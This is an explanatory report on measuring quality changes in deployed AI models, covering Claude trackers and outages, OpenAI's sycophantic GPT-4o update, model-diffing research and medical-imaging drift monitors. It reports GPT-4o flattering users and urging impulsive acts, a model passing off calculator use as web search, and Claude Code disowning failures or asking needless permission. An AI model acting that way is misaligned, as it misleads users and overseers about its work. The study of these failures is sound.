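### Other public trackers

A week later, another benchmark showed a much larger fall than MarginLab's 4 points. Context Studios' *Claude Opus 4.6 Is Getting Slower* reported that Opus 4.6 had scored 68.3% on BridgeBench's test of factual accuracy on 13 April, down from 83.3%. These scores come from two single runs, and a 15-point difference is significant at the 5% level only if each run contains about 60 independent questions or more. Even then, one retest can't distinguish a lasting decline from a temporary one.

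Brown, in *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, used the median of each model's first 14 daily SWE-Bench-Pro scores as its baseline, so that a change of model would not be mistaken for drift. The baseline was about 54% for Opus 4.6 and 65% for Opus 4.7. If each day had 50 tasks, as in MarginLab's test, this 11-point rise is much too large to be due to chance.

Brown's other conclusions are weaker. After about a month at 65%, Claude Code scored 52% on the latest day, which Brown called a real drift past the 5% threshold. With 50 tasks, a 13-point fall has a p-value slightly above 5%, and such a fall could have occurred on any of 95 days. Brown's own advice is not to trust a single bad day. Brown also describes OpenAI's competing agent, Codex, as flat because three successive models scored 58%, 54% and 56%. Samples of this size would often miss a difference of less than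 about 7 points, so one of those models could have been noticeably better than another. Brown sells access to models from many developers and uses the results to argue against depending on a single developer.

Running a tracker through a subscription is cheap, but it creates gaps in the data. *Did They Nerf Claude?* asks Claude models 50 expert-level science questions twice a day through Claude Code. Its maintainer has removed 27 sets of results, 6 because they used 200 questions instead of 50, and 21 because the subscription reached its weekly limit or some answers failed to arrive. Removing incomplete runs is sensible if the rule is fixed in advance, but customers also experience failures on Anthropic's side, and a tracker that deletes them measures only how well the model answers when everything works. Science questions would also probably not reveal a fault in how Claude Code edits files.

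AI Stupid Level, another public monitor, combines coding, reasoning and tool use into one score and checks it with Page-Hinkley charts, which the previous section described. These charts are better suited to detecting gradual change than a daily threshold is. In early December 2026, AI Stupid Level's *claude opus 5* page showed no sustained decline in that model over roughly 75 days. However, tool use makes up a quarter of the combined score, so a 10-point fall in tool use alone would lower the total by only 2.5 points.

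All of these trackers depend on somebody choosing tasks that resemble real work. Benenson (2026), in *Introducing: Code Canary*, tried to avoid this by asking programmers to report after each of their own sessions whether the agent completed the task, how good the code was and how many corrections it needed. The project publishes the combined ratings by tool, language and type of task. With enough users, it could cover far more kinds of work than 50 fixed tasks.

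But ratings can change with people's expectations or projects, even if the agent doesn't change. In the January thread, a developer of another AI product described announcing improvements before they had reached users. Customers immediately wrote in to praise the return of the "missing" performance, although they were still using the old version. A well-publicised alarm could similarly lower the ratings of an agent that had not changed.

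## Two periods of degraded Claude responses that internal checks missed

In 2025 and again in 2026, users complained about Claude's answers for weeks before Anthropic found the causes, even though the company has far more data on Claude than any outside tracker and can record which server handled each request. Anthropic's own reports are the main source for both episodes. They include dates and causes, but not the size of the tests that missed the problems.

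### Three server faults in August and September 2025

On 5 August 2025, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the company's routing software began sending some ordinary requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for inputs of up to a million tokens, where the answers were worse. The error initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread work across its servers made it much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

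The routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up requests usually went to the same server as the first. Some users therefore got bad answers for a whole session while others noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message routed to the wrong kind of server.

The second fault began on 25 August, when a configuration error on the TPU servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and code contained obvious syntax errors. This affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, the programmer Simon Willison quoted an earlier notice in which Anthropic said it had reversed a software update after 56.5 hours of worse answers from Opus 4.1. The dates match the token corruption, and if this was the same fault,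 Anthropic removed it from Opus 4.1 five days before it removed it from Sonnet 4.

The third fault was in how the software picks tokens. It finds the most likely tokens, then chooses one of them at random. On TPUs it found them with a fast approximate method, but a compiler error sometimes made that method return completely wrong results. In December 2024, Anthropic had noticed that the most likely token occasionally disappeared at temperature zero, and had added a workaround. Anthropic removed the workaround on 26 August 2025 because it believed it had fixed the cause, and this exposed the compiler error.

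The error occurred only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and even switching on debugging tools could change it. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the error in Haiku 3.5. The 9 September entry in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), also lists Sonnet 4, but the company could not reproduce the error in that model.

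### Noisy evaluations and conflicting complaints

Anthropic normally tests a change with benchmarks and safety evaluations, and releases it to a small group first. It later concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. It also concluded that they missed the degradation partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. An agent that writes a syntax error usually sees an error message, corrects the line and completes the task. The pass rate stays the same, but the user waits longer and uses more tokens.

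When Claude recovers from an error, researchers can miss it too. *Between the Commits* (2026), a study of a codebase written entirely by AI, searched Claude Code's session transcripts because the project's saved versions don't show bugs that Claude fixed before saving.

User complaints, the other possible warning, began in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from the normal variation in feedback until late that month. Each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports didn't suggest a single cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routing change. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Anthropic had some reason to discount complaints because, as Willison noted, they often turn out to be unfounded.

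### A fault in 0.8% of requests

Even a well-designed evaluation would have struggled to detect the routing fault in its first weeks. Suppose Claude normally completes 60% of a set of tasks, but fails every task that reaches the wrong server. If 0.8% of tasks do, the overall pass rate falls from 60% to 59.52%, or by about half a point. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from $p_1$ to $p_2$ at the 5% level, a monitor needs

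$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent tasks in each period. Here that is about 160,000 before the change and 160,000 after it.

Anthropic doesn't say how much worse the misrouted answers were, but Claude presumably still completed many of the tasks. The table therefore includes a milder fault that lowers the pass rate on affected tasks from 60% to 45%.

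| Share of tasks affected | Tasks per period if affected tasks always fail | Tasks per period if 45% of affected tasks succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 160,000 | 2,600,000 |
| 16% | 420 | 6,600 |
| 100% | 10 | 170 |

The tasks must also be independent, which is harder to arrange with sticky routing. Fifty tasks in one session may all go to the same server, in which case they provide no more information about the routing than a single task would. Even 50 separate sessions have a 67% chance of missing a fault that affects 0.8% of sessions.

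A more specific measure can reveal a fault in far fewer samples. Suppose stray Thai or Chinese characters normally appear in one English answer in 100,000, and a fault raises this to one in 1,000. Among 10,000 answers, about ten would contain them instead of the usual zero. If the same fault ruined one task in 1,000, detecting it as a drop from a 60% pass rate would take more than ten million tasks in each period. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters to its release process. The check is a good test for this fault, but it would miss the other two if they produced worse answers in ordinary English.

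### Testing each group of servers separately

A provider can avoid much of the dilution by recording which server handled each task and comparing results separately for each group of servers. Suppose there are 125 groups of equal size and the fault affects one of them, which is 0.8% of the traffic. If the provider knew which group to check, it would need only 10 tasks per period to detect the total failure and 170 to detect the milder fault, as in the bottom row of the table.

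Since it doesn't know, it has to check all 125, and at a 5% threshold about six healthy groups would set off an alarm each time. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. Here that gives 0.04% for each group, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less. Each group then needs 19 tasks per period to detect the total failure and about 420 to detect the milder fault.

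Across all 125 groups, that comes to about 2,400 and 52,000 tasks. The extra comparisons roughly double the number of tasks needed per group, but the monitor still needs about 50 to 70 times fewer tasks than one that tracks only the overall average.

Splitting the data into groups makes a change harder to detect when it affects every group equally. A single overall test needs about 4,200 tasks per period to detect a 3-point fall. With 125 separate tests, each group would need about 10,000 tasks, or about 1.3 million in total. The best approach is therefore to run both the overall and group tests on the same data, with a stricter threshold for each.

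The groups being compared also have to separate affected responses from unaffected ones. To find the 2025 routing error, a monitor would have had to record the server that handled each request, not the one that should have. Testing the long-input servers directly, with long inputs, might have shown nothing wrong. Comparing responses by model and chip type would have shown the two TPU faults most clearly. Customers can't make any of these comparisons because they don't know which server handled their requests.

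### Three product changes in March and April 2026

The second episode affected Claude Code and two related products but not the API, so probes sent through the API would not have detected it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes.

The first change, the lower default reasoning effort mentioned in the previous section, was deliberate. At high effort, Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests showed that medium effort was much faster for most tasks but slightly less capable, and the company told users about the change in a dialog box. The tests had therefore detected the effect, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind. The change is hard to reconcile with the company's statement that it never intentionally degrades its models, unless that statement covers only the models and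 not the product's settings.

The second change, on 26 March, was meant to make it quicker to resume a session after a break. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning once. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn, so Claude had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users found Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic believes the bug also used up users' allowances faster, because the servers could no longer reuse earlier computation.

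The bug got past code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff, many of whom ran versions of Claude Code built for testing new features. When engineers tried the public version, a separate change to how the program displays reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. An internal experiment further complicated the search for the cause, which took more than a week. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

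Most importantly, the bug appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, so a benchmark that runs each task from start to finish never triggers it, however many tasks it includes. Anthropic calls such sessions a corner case, but in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) says he had 11 of them open at the time and estimates that he spent more time in them than in recently started ones.

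Splitting the tests by session type would take relatively few tasks here, though it is hard to know in advance that idle time matters. Suppose a tenth of test sessions resume after an idle hour, and the bug lowers their pass rate from 60% to 45%. The overall rate falls by 1.5 points, which takes about 17,000 tasks per period to detect. Testing fresh and resumed sessions separately, with a significance threshold of 2.5% for each, takes about 410 tasks per period in total.

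The third change was a system prompt instruction that Anthropic added on 16 April with the release of Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length. It limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no decline. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the system prompt to measure their effects on a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

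The earlier tests may have been too small to detect the drop. If the drop was 3 percentage points, detecting it takes 4,200 tasks for each version of the prompt, as calculated above. If the 3% was relative, the drop was only 1.8 points, and detecting it takes about 11,700 tasks per version. Running both versions on the same tasks would reduce these numbers.

Running more evaluations also produces more false alarms. But even if Anthropic ran 20 evaluations at a 5% threshold, the chance that at least one would show a false drop for both models is about 1%, so the finding is probably real.

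The three changes affected different users at different times, and Anthropic again found the early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation. On 14 April, Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had responded to complaints by pointing to the lower effort setting. Anthropic had fixed the deletion bug by then, but it did not publish its full account until 23 April.

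### A baseline from 6,852 session files

The most detailed evidence from users was an audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files from 30 January to 1 April 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* credits it to Stella Laurenzo, who published it on GitHub. The engineer benvanik (2026) posted a text with the same figures, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, and added that Claude had written the text from his own data.

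The audit looks at what Claude did during real work rather than on test tasks. Its measures include how many files Claude read for each edit and how often it edited a file it had not recently read.

| Period | Files read per edit | Edits without a recent read | User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January–12 February | 6.6 | 6.2% | 0.9 |
| 13 February–7 March | 2.8 | 24.2% | 1.9 |
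| 8–23 March | 2.0 | 33.7% | 5.9 |

These differences are much too large to be sampling noise, and a pass rate does not measure the habits they describe. But they could come from changes in the engineer's work as well as from changes in Claude. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project. In early March he increased this to between five and ten or more, across ten projects. The total number of edits rose from about 1,160 in the first two-week period (if 72 edits were 6.2% of the total) to about 14,900 in the 16 days from 8 March, by the same calculation.

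An engineer supervising ten agents can give each less guidance, and new projects may need different amounts of reading. About a quarter of March's requests came from agents that other agents had started, often to do research. If one agent read a file and another edited it, the audit may have counted an edit without a read, depending on how it combined their records.

The baseline was also short and unstable. It covered only three weeks, because Claude had deleted most of the engineer's January logs, and the weekly number of files read per edit fell from 21.8 to 5.2 in that time. A default setting also changed during those weeks. Cherny wrote on Hacker News that on 9 February, when Opus 4.6 launched, Claude Code began letting the model decide how long to think.

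That date fits the audit better than 4 March, when Anthropic lowered the default effort. The audit estimates the length of Claude's reasoning from a coded signature that accompanies it, and the two correlate at 0.97 where both are visible. The estimated median fell from 2,200 characters in early February to 720 late that month. It was 560 in the first five days of March and 600 after 12 March, so it did not fall when the default changed. Claude, the work or both had changed in February, and Anthropic's report doesn't include that change among the three causes. In a later discussion, a commenter took bcherny to mean that the new mode sometimes allowed too little thinking.

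The audit attributes the decline partly to a change that hid Claude's reasoning from users, because complaints grew as the reasoning disappeared from the logs. Cherny replied that the change affected only the display. The fact that both happened in the same week is weak evidence that the change caused the decline, particularly because so much else changed that month.

Some of the counts are unreliable too. The audit lists 5,608 user prompts in February but only 1,498 requests to the model, although each prompt should have produced at least one. The rise in requests in March was therefore probably smaller than the reported 80-fold. *Between the Commits* warns that Claude Code's raw logs often repeat earlier events when the program condenses a long session, so anyone building a baseline from them must first remove the duplicates.

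One script checked for Claude stopping early, asking for unnecessary permission or disowning a failure. It went off 173 times after 8 March and never before. But the engineer wrote it in response to such incidents, so it may have caught none earlier only because it did not yet exist. Searching the February transcripts for the script's list of phrases would give a proper baseline.

Anthropic later confirmed the audit's finding that Claude Code had got worse, but the audit can't show how much of the measured change came from Claude. To estimate that, one could compare sessions from the same project with the same number of agents, or repeat some of February's tasks with the later version. benvanik suggests that Anthropic track his script's alarm rate across all users. Changes in one person's work would then largely cancel out, though a fault limited to a few sessions would again have little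 effect on the overall rate.

Measuring finished work avoids some of these problems but may be far less sensitive. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026), by Yining Hua of Harvard, examined public pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that Claude Code had helped to write. In June 2026, a US export-control order cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks, and most of its users in Claude Code went back to the older Opus 4.8. According to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), the rate at which projects accepted their changes barely changed. Developers may have corrected the weaker model's mistakes, or the better model may not have mattered for this work. If switching models barely affects the acceptance rate, a fault in a few sessions is unlikely to show up in it.

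### What Anthropic changed

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised to develop evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and to run them continuously on the servers customers use. It also promised better tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy. It fixed the token-selection fault by switching to an exact method, which no longer slowed the servers as much as before.

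These measures addressed faults in the servers, but the 2026 faults were in the product. A harness fault reached users in January 2026, and the deletion bug and the length limit followed within three months. The new server tests could have worked perfectly and still missed all three, so these faults show only that the broader problem of narrow evaluations remained.

In April 2026 Anthropic said more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code, and every change to the system prompt would go through a broad set of evaluations for each model. Changes that might make Claude less capable would get a longer trial period and a gradual release. If the company chooses the first users at random, those still on the old version form a control group over the same dates, which removes the main weakness of before-and-after comparisons like the audit. Anthropic would still need to compare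 each type of session separately to find a problem like the deletion bug.

Anthropic is also improving its automated code reviewer. When engineers gave it the faulty changes along with the related code, Opus 4.7 found the deletion bug and Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but the engineers already knew those changes contained a bug, so the test doesn't show how often the reviewer would raise false alarms about harmless changes.

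Little public evidence shows how well the 2026 remedies have worked. InfoQ reports that one Reddit user still found brevity instructions in the system prompt after Anthropic had withdrawn the length limit, and wrote a script to counteract them. InfoQ treats the improvement the user reported as confirmation that such instructions do harm, but that improvement is one person's impression, with no measured baseline.

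## The sycophantic GPT-4o update and the search for unforeseen changes

Anthropic's evaluations measured the ability that suffered, though too imprecisely or in the wrong kind of session. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The update changed a trait that none of OpenAI's release tests measured. The model became sycophantic, giving answers geared to pleasing users at the expense of honesty. These answers flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

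### What OpenAI's tests showed

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fuller of the company's two accounts of the update. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that makes highly rewarded answers more likely. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because people sometimes favour answers that agree with them. In a shorter post a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

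Before the release, evaluations on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small group of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release process included no test for sycophancy. The company released the update because of the good test results, despite a few testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

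The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The evaluations on fixed prompts may all have been accurate. A model can start praising everyone who asks it a maths problem while still solving the same share of problems, and a monitor that tracks maths scores will correctly show no change in them.

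The change probably showed up in the A/B test as an improvement. The test counted thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn them. A better model and a more flattering one would both get more of these ratings. An evaluation is a much weaker check once training has used the same quantity as a reward.

That left the testers' impressions, which were hard to weigh against the numbers. A blind trial might have helped. OpenAI could have given the testers unlabelled answers from both versions and checked whether they could tell which was which, and what differences they relied on.

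### Letting a language model propose the differences

The toxicity test described earlier can track a trait over time, but only if someone has chosen it beforehand. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated version of the blind trial that needs no list of traits. It compares a model with a modified version of itself.

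Both versions answer the same prompts, which come from three public collections. Persona has statements about 135 traits, such as agreeableness, and the model indicates whether it would make each statement. BOLD has the opening words of Wikipedia sentences for the model to complete. TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions. Persona's prompts are already grouped by trait, and the researchers sort BOLD's prompts into 50 groups by topic and TruthfulQA's into 15.

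They then divide each group's prompts into two parts. GPT-5 reads 20 answers by each version to prompts from the first part and describes in about 100 words how the two versions differ. They use the second part to test that description. Another language model, the discriminator, reads the description and a single prompt with its answer, without being told which version wrote the answer. It rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the original model as described.

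The split is necessary because two batches of 20 answers always differ, even if the same model wrote both. GPT-5 would pick out the most striking of these chance differences, and its description would fit those 40 answers well but do no better than chance on new ones. Pope and colleagues put all the answers to one prompt on the same side of the split. Otherwise, a description that applied to only a few prompts could pass the test because near-copies of the same answers appeared on both sides.

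A Mann-Whitney test then checks whether the AUC, here the chance that a random answer from the original model gets a higher rating than one from the modified model, is above one half. With $N$ ratings, half for each version, a description passes if

$$\mathrm{AUC} > 0.5 + \frac{z}{\sqrt{3N}}$$

where $z$ is 1.64 for a 5% threshold. With 120 ratings, the AUC has to be at least 0.587.

### One hundred traits at a 5% threshold

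Each comparison of two models involves 200 descriptions, so some would pass an uncorrected 5% threshold by chance. The same problem affects any developer who tries to avoid the GPT-4o mistake by measuring more traits.

Suppose a developer tests 100 traits for change, each at a 5% significance level. If nothing has changed, the tests will raise five false alarms on average, and the chance of at least one is 99.4% if the tests are independent. If ten traits have changed, each by an amount the test detects 80% of the time, the developer will get on average eight true alarms and 4.5 false ones, so more than a third of the alarms will be false.

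The Bonferroni correction, introduced in the previous section, lowers the threshold for each trait to 0.05%. At that threshold, the test detects only a quarter of the real changes.

Pope and colleagues use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the false discovery rate, the average share of alarms that are false. It sorts the $M$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank $i$ for which

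$$p_{(i)} \le \frac{i}{M}\,q$$

where $q$ is the acceptable share, here 5%. Everything up to that rank counts as a discovery. With five p-values of 0.1%, 1.2%, 2.5%, 3.6% and 30%, the limits are 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%, so the first four pass. Bonferroni would accept only the first.

A developer can also retest the flagged traits on fresh prompts. The table compares the average results for the 100 traits.

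| Procedure | Real changes found (of 10) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5% threshold for each trait | 8 | 4.5 |
| Bonferroni | 2.5 | 0.05 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | about 4 | about 0.2 |
| 5% threshold, then a retest at 5% | 6.4 | 0.2 |

The retest works well for the amount of work it takes. If each trait has its own prompts, retesting the dozen or so flagged traits adds about an eighth to the total.

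Testing more traits takes fewer extra answers than the number of chance alarms suggests. To restore 80% power with the Bonferroni correction, the developer needs 2.4 times as many answers per trait for 100 traits, and 3.1 times as many for 1,000. The developer has no chance of detecting a change in a trait left off the list. It can also give the most important traits a larger share of the 5% false-alarm rate, for example by testing sycophancy at 2.5% and dividing the other 2.5% among the remaining 99. The chance of any false alarm is still at most 5%, and the power for sycophancy falls only from 80% to about 71%.

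### Ten edited facts and talk of Albania

Pope and colleagues applied their method to three modified Llama models, all small and fairly old. DeepSeek had trained the first on the written reasoning of its R1 model. Pope and colleagues made the second by directly editing a model's weights to change ten facts. Other researchers had trained the third to forget Harry Potter. The table shows how many descriptions passed, averaged over three runs.

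| Modification | Persona (of 135) | BOLD (of 50) | TruthfulQA (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on R1's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Ten edited facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

On a standard test that compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no", the edited model's agreement with the Persona statements had moved by only about 1.5 percentage points on average. Yet its longer answers often turned to the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. It also described entertainers as exiles and political prisoners, and turned ordinary questions into psychological questionnaires. One of the ten edits had taught the model that a man called Abel Seyler was living in Tirana, Albania's capital, when he died. Someone choosing traits to test in advance would be unlikely to include how often the model mentions Albania.

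The Harry Potter model is a rough check on false alarms. None of its Persona descriptions passed in any of the three runs, whereas an uncorrected 5% test would pass about seven of 135 per run even if nothing had changed. On BOLD, the model more often left sentences unfinished or completed them vaguely, but the effect was mild (AUC at most 0.644).

Under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a small difference is more likely to pass if the models also differ in many other ways. For the reasoning model, 108 of the 135 Persona descriptions passed, so the weakest of them needed a p-value of only 4%, and an AUC of 0.593 was enough. If it had been the only real difference, it would have needed an AUC of about 0.68. About five of the 108 could be false positives, and the procedure does not indicate which.

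A description can also pass when only part of it is right, because GPT-5 tends to put several differences into one description and a single accurate clause may be enough for the discriminator to tell the models apart. The number that pass also depends on which model is the discriminator. When the researchers tried two others, the average for the edited model fell from 29 to 14 with one and 17 with the other, though the order of the three modifications stayed the same.

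In a separate experiment, Pope and colleagues tested the method on known changes. They instructed a Gemini model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a Buddhist or a narcissist, and checked whether the method could identify the persona from prompts about 35 other traits. It succeeded for all 36 personas in all four runs, but only one of as many as 35 descriptions had to match. If the language model that judged the matches wrongly accepted just 5% of descriptions, it would find at least one match in 83% of sets of 35. The average across prompt groups is better evidence, and 65% of them led to a description of the planted persona. The figure ranged from 88% for the persona that wanted to influence the world to 10% for the one that opposed LGBTQ rights, a view the model tended not to express.

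### Differences that stay hidden

The method can find only changes that appear in the answers to the chosen prompts. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested two similar methods on 1,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots. Both methods found that a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables than the stable version, an undocumented change. A direct count confirmed this, finding tables in 13.9% of the preview version's answers and 0.7% of the stable version's. But neither method detected that another model had learned to assume its user was a woman, because the model never stated this assumption in its answers to these prompts. Both methods instead picked up a side effect of the training, which was that the model's answers had become shorter and less detailed.

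Rare behaviour is also hard to find. Kempf and colleagues examined a model trained on risky financial advice. A description of its advice as harmful picked out the right model every time, but applied to only 3.4% of the test prompts. Such a difference would be hard to detect with Pope and colleagues' test. If the discriminator recognised every harmful answer but rated all the others at random, the AUC would be 0.517. Detecting a difference that small 80% of the time would take about 7,100 ratings, even without any correction, and Pope and colleagues used at most 400.

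The change in GPT-4o was probably common enough for the method to find, since it became obvious within three days. The method costs about 9 cents per description, or $18 for 200, plus the cost of the models' answers. But the prompts would have had to include people sharing plans, worries or grievances. The method is also applied to one answer at a time, whereas OpenAI at first blamed a failure to consider how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. The resulting list would also have included every intended change, so someone at OpenAI would still have had to recognise that one item was a reason to stop the release.

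### Sycophancy tests since 2025

After the episode, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B tests look good. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports the first results. On a fixed set of conversations resembling real use, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, the fast model gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

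OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5, which weakens this evidence just as thumbs-up ratings weakened the 2025 A/B test. A model can learn to avoid what the grader recognises as flattery and still flatter in other ways. The A/B figures are more reassuring because they come from real conversations, but OpenAI does not say whether a different grader produced them. In October 2025, OpenAI added evaluation sets for related problems, including emotional reliance on the chatbot.

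Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists sycophancy among the traits the company investigated before release. Anthropic's broadest test uses one model to simulate users and situations, and another to grade how Claude behaves. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the company's April 2026 system card, the test covers about 30 traits in 2,300 sessions.

Measuring many traits together can show when fixing one makes another worse. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than the previous version but gave slightly more "wet blanket" answers, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

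Some false alarms come from the grader. Correcting for the number of tests doesn't remove them, and a larger sample can make them look more convincing. For example, OpenAI investigated a low score for hateful content in the GPT-5.5 system card and found that it came from requests to translate offensive text, which OpenAI's rules allow.

OpenAI has since tried to reduce its dependence on hand-picked test prompts. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations from users who allow this, removes the old model's answer and has the new model write its own. Graders count known problems, and an automated audit searches for new ones. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, the company recorded forecasts of how often 20 kinds of bad behaviour would occur, then compared them with the rates in real use. Across this and earlier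 releases, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 and the worst by about 10.

When OpenAI applied the audit to past releases, it found "calculator hacking", in which a model used its web browser as a calculator and presented this as a search. This was the only new kind of misbehaviour the company had identified in that period, so there is only one case of the audit succeeding. The method also can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replayed ones.

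## Chest X-ray classifiers when COVID-19 arrived

The Claude and GPT-4o failures began when a developer changed something. A change in the cases a model receives, called input drift, can also make it less reliable, even if nobody changes the model. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied a large natural example, the arrival of COVID-19 in March 2020.

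The study used 239,235 chest X-rays of 78,542 adults, taken between 2016 and 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, a three-site hospital group in Mississauga, Ontario. The classifier gives each X-ray a probability for each of 14 findings, such as pneumonia. The researchers fine-tuned it on 10,000 images from the first half of 2016 and did not update it after that. The classifier gives the same image the same scores every time, so the noise floor comes from month-to-month differences in patients.

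The researchers compared three approaches: tracking the classifier's accuracy, monitoring the images, and monitoring the classifier's outputs. They also monitored images and outputs together. They measured accuracy mainly by the AUROC (called AUC in earlier sections) for separating images with a finding from images without it, averaged over the findings.

### From an X-ray to an alarm

An X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 50,176 numbers, too many to compare directly. Kore and colleagues therefore reduced each image to 512 numbers with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and then rebuild them. The classifier's 14 probabilities are a shorter summary, limited to what the classifier is trained to detect. The combined monitor rescales both summaries and joins them into 526 numbers per image.

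The monitor then compares two groups of images. For the COVID-19 experiment, it drew 500 images from a 30-day reference window and 500 from a more recent 30-day window, with a 30-day gap between the windows to make the same patients less likely to appear in both. It measured the distance between the groups with the maximum mean discrepancy, the statistic used earlier to compare endpoints, and raised an alarm if a permutation test gave a p-value below 5%.

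The permutation test checks whether two windows differ at all, and in a hospital they nearly always do. Another approach, also used in logprob tracking, sets the threshold from past variation. The monitor measures the distance between the reference window and each of many earlier windows in which nothing was known to be wrong. It raises an alarm when the latest window's distance is more than $k$ standard deviations above the average of those earlier distances.

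Suppose a classifier's average pneumonia score is 12% in the reference period, and monthly averages normally vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the alarm limits are three standard deviations away, at 9% and 15%, a month at 17% sets off an alarm. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a test comparing 4,000 images from each period will flag any difference above about 0.9 points, so it will flag more than a third of ordinary months.

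Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, found that two standard monitors based on p-values regularly raised alarms on chest X-rays from Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston when nothing substantial had changed. They used a distance score with a fixed threshold instead.

A larger $k$ reduces false alarms but delays detection. *KAISEN* (2026) used 48 artificial shifts to test a monitor for models that predict patients' risks. With a threshold of six standard deviations, the monitor caught 40 of the shifts after an average of 2.5 windows, or roughly 3,000 patients, and raised 27 false alarms. In a smaller validation run, a threshold of eight standard deviations eliminated the false alarms, but the average delay grew from 1.25 windows at the lowest threshold to 5.25 at the highest. The paper recommends no default, because the right threshold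 depends on how many false alarms a hospital will accept.

### Spring 2020 in Mississauga and Boston

In Mississauga, the average AUROC hardly changed during the first wave. The combined monitor detected both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, "though with a delay". Kore and colleagues do not say how long the delay was. A 30-day window makes some delay unavoidable, since a week after a sudden change only about 23% of the images in the window were taken after it. When patients stayed away from hospital, the researchers also had to lengthen the windows to include 500 images. They report the COVID-19 result only for the combined monitor, so it is unclear whether monitoring the images or the outputs alone would have detected the change.

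Five hundred images were enough because the change was large. In a separate experiment, the researchers replaced part of the recent sample with images of men. With 500 images, the monitor did not detect this even when they replaced half the sample, but with 4,000 it did when they replaced 40%. This hospital group collects about 4,000 usable images a month, but a hospital that takes 500 a month would need eight months to collect that many.

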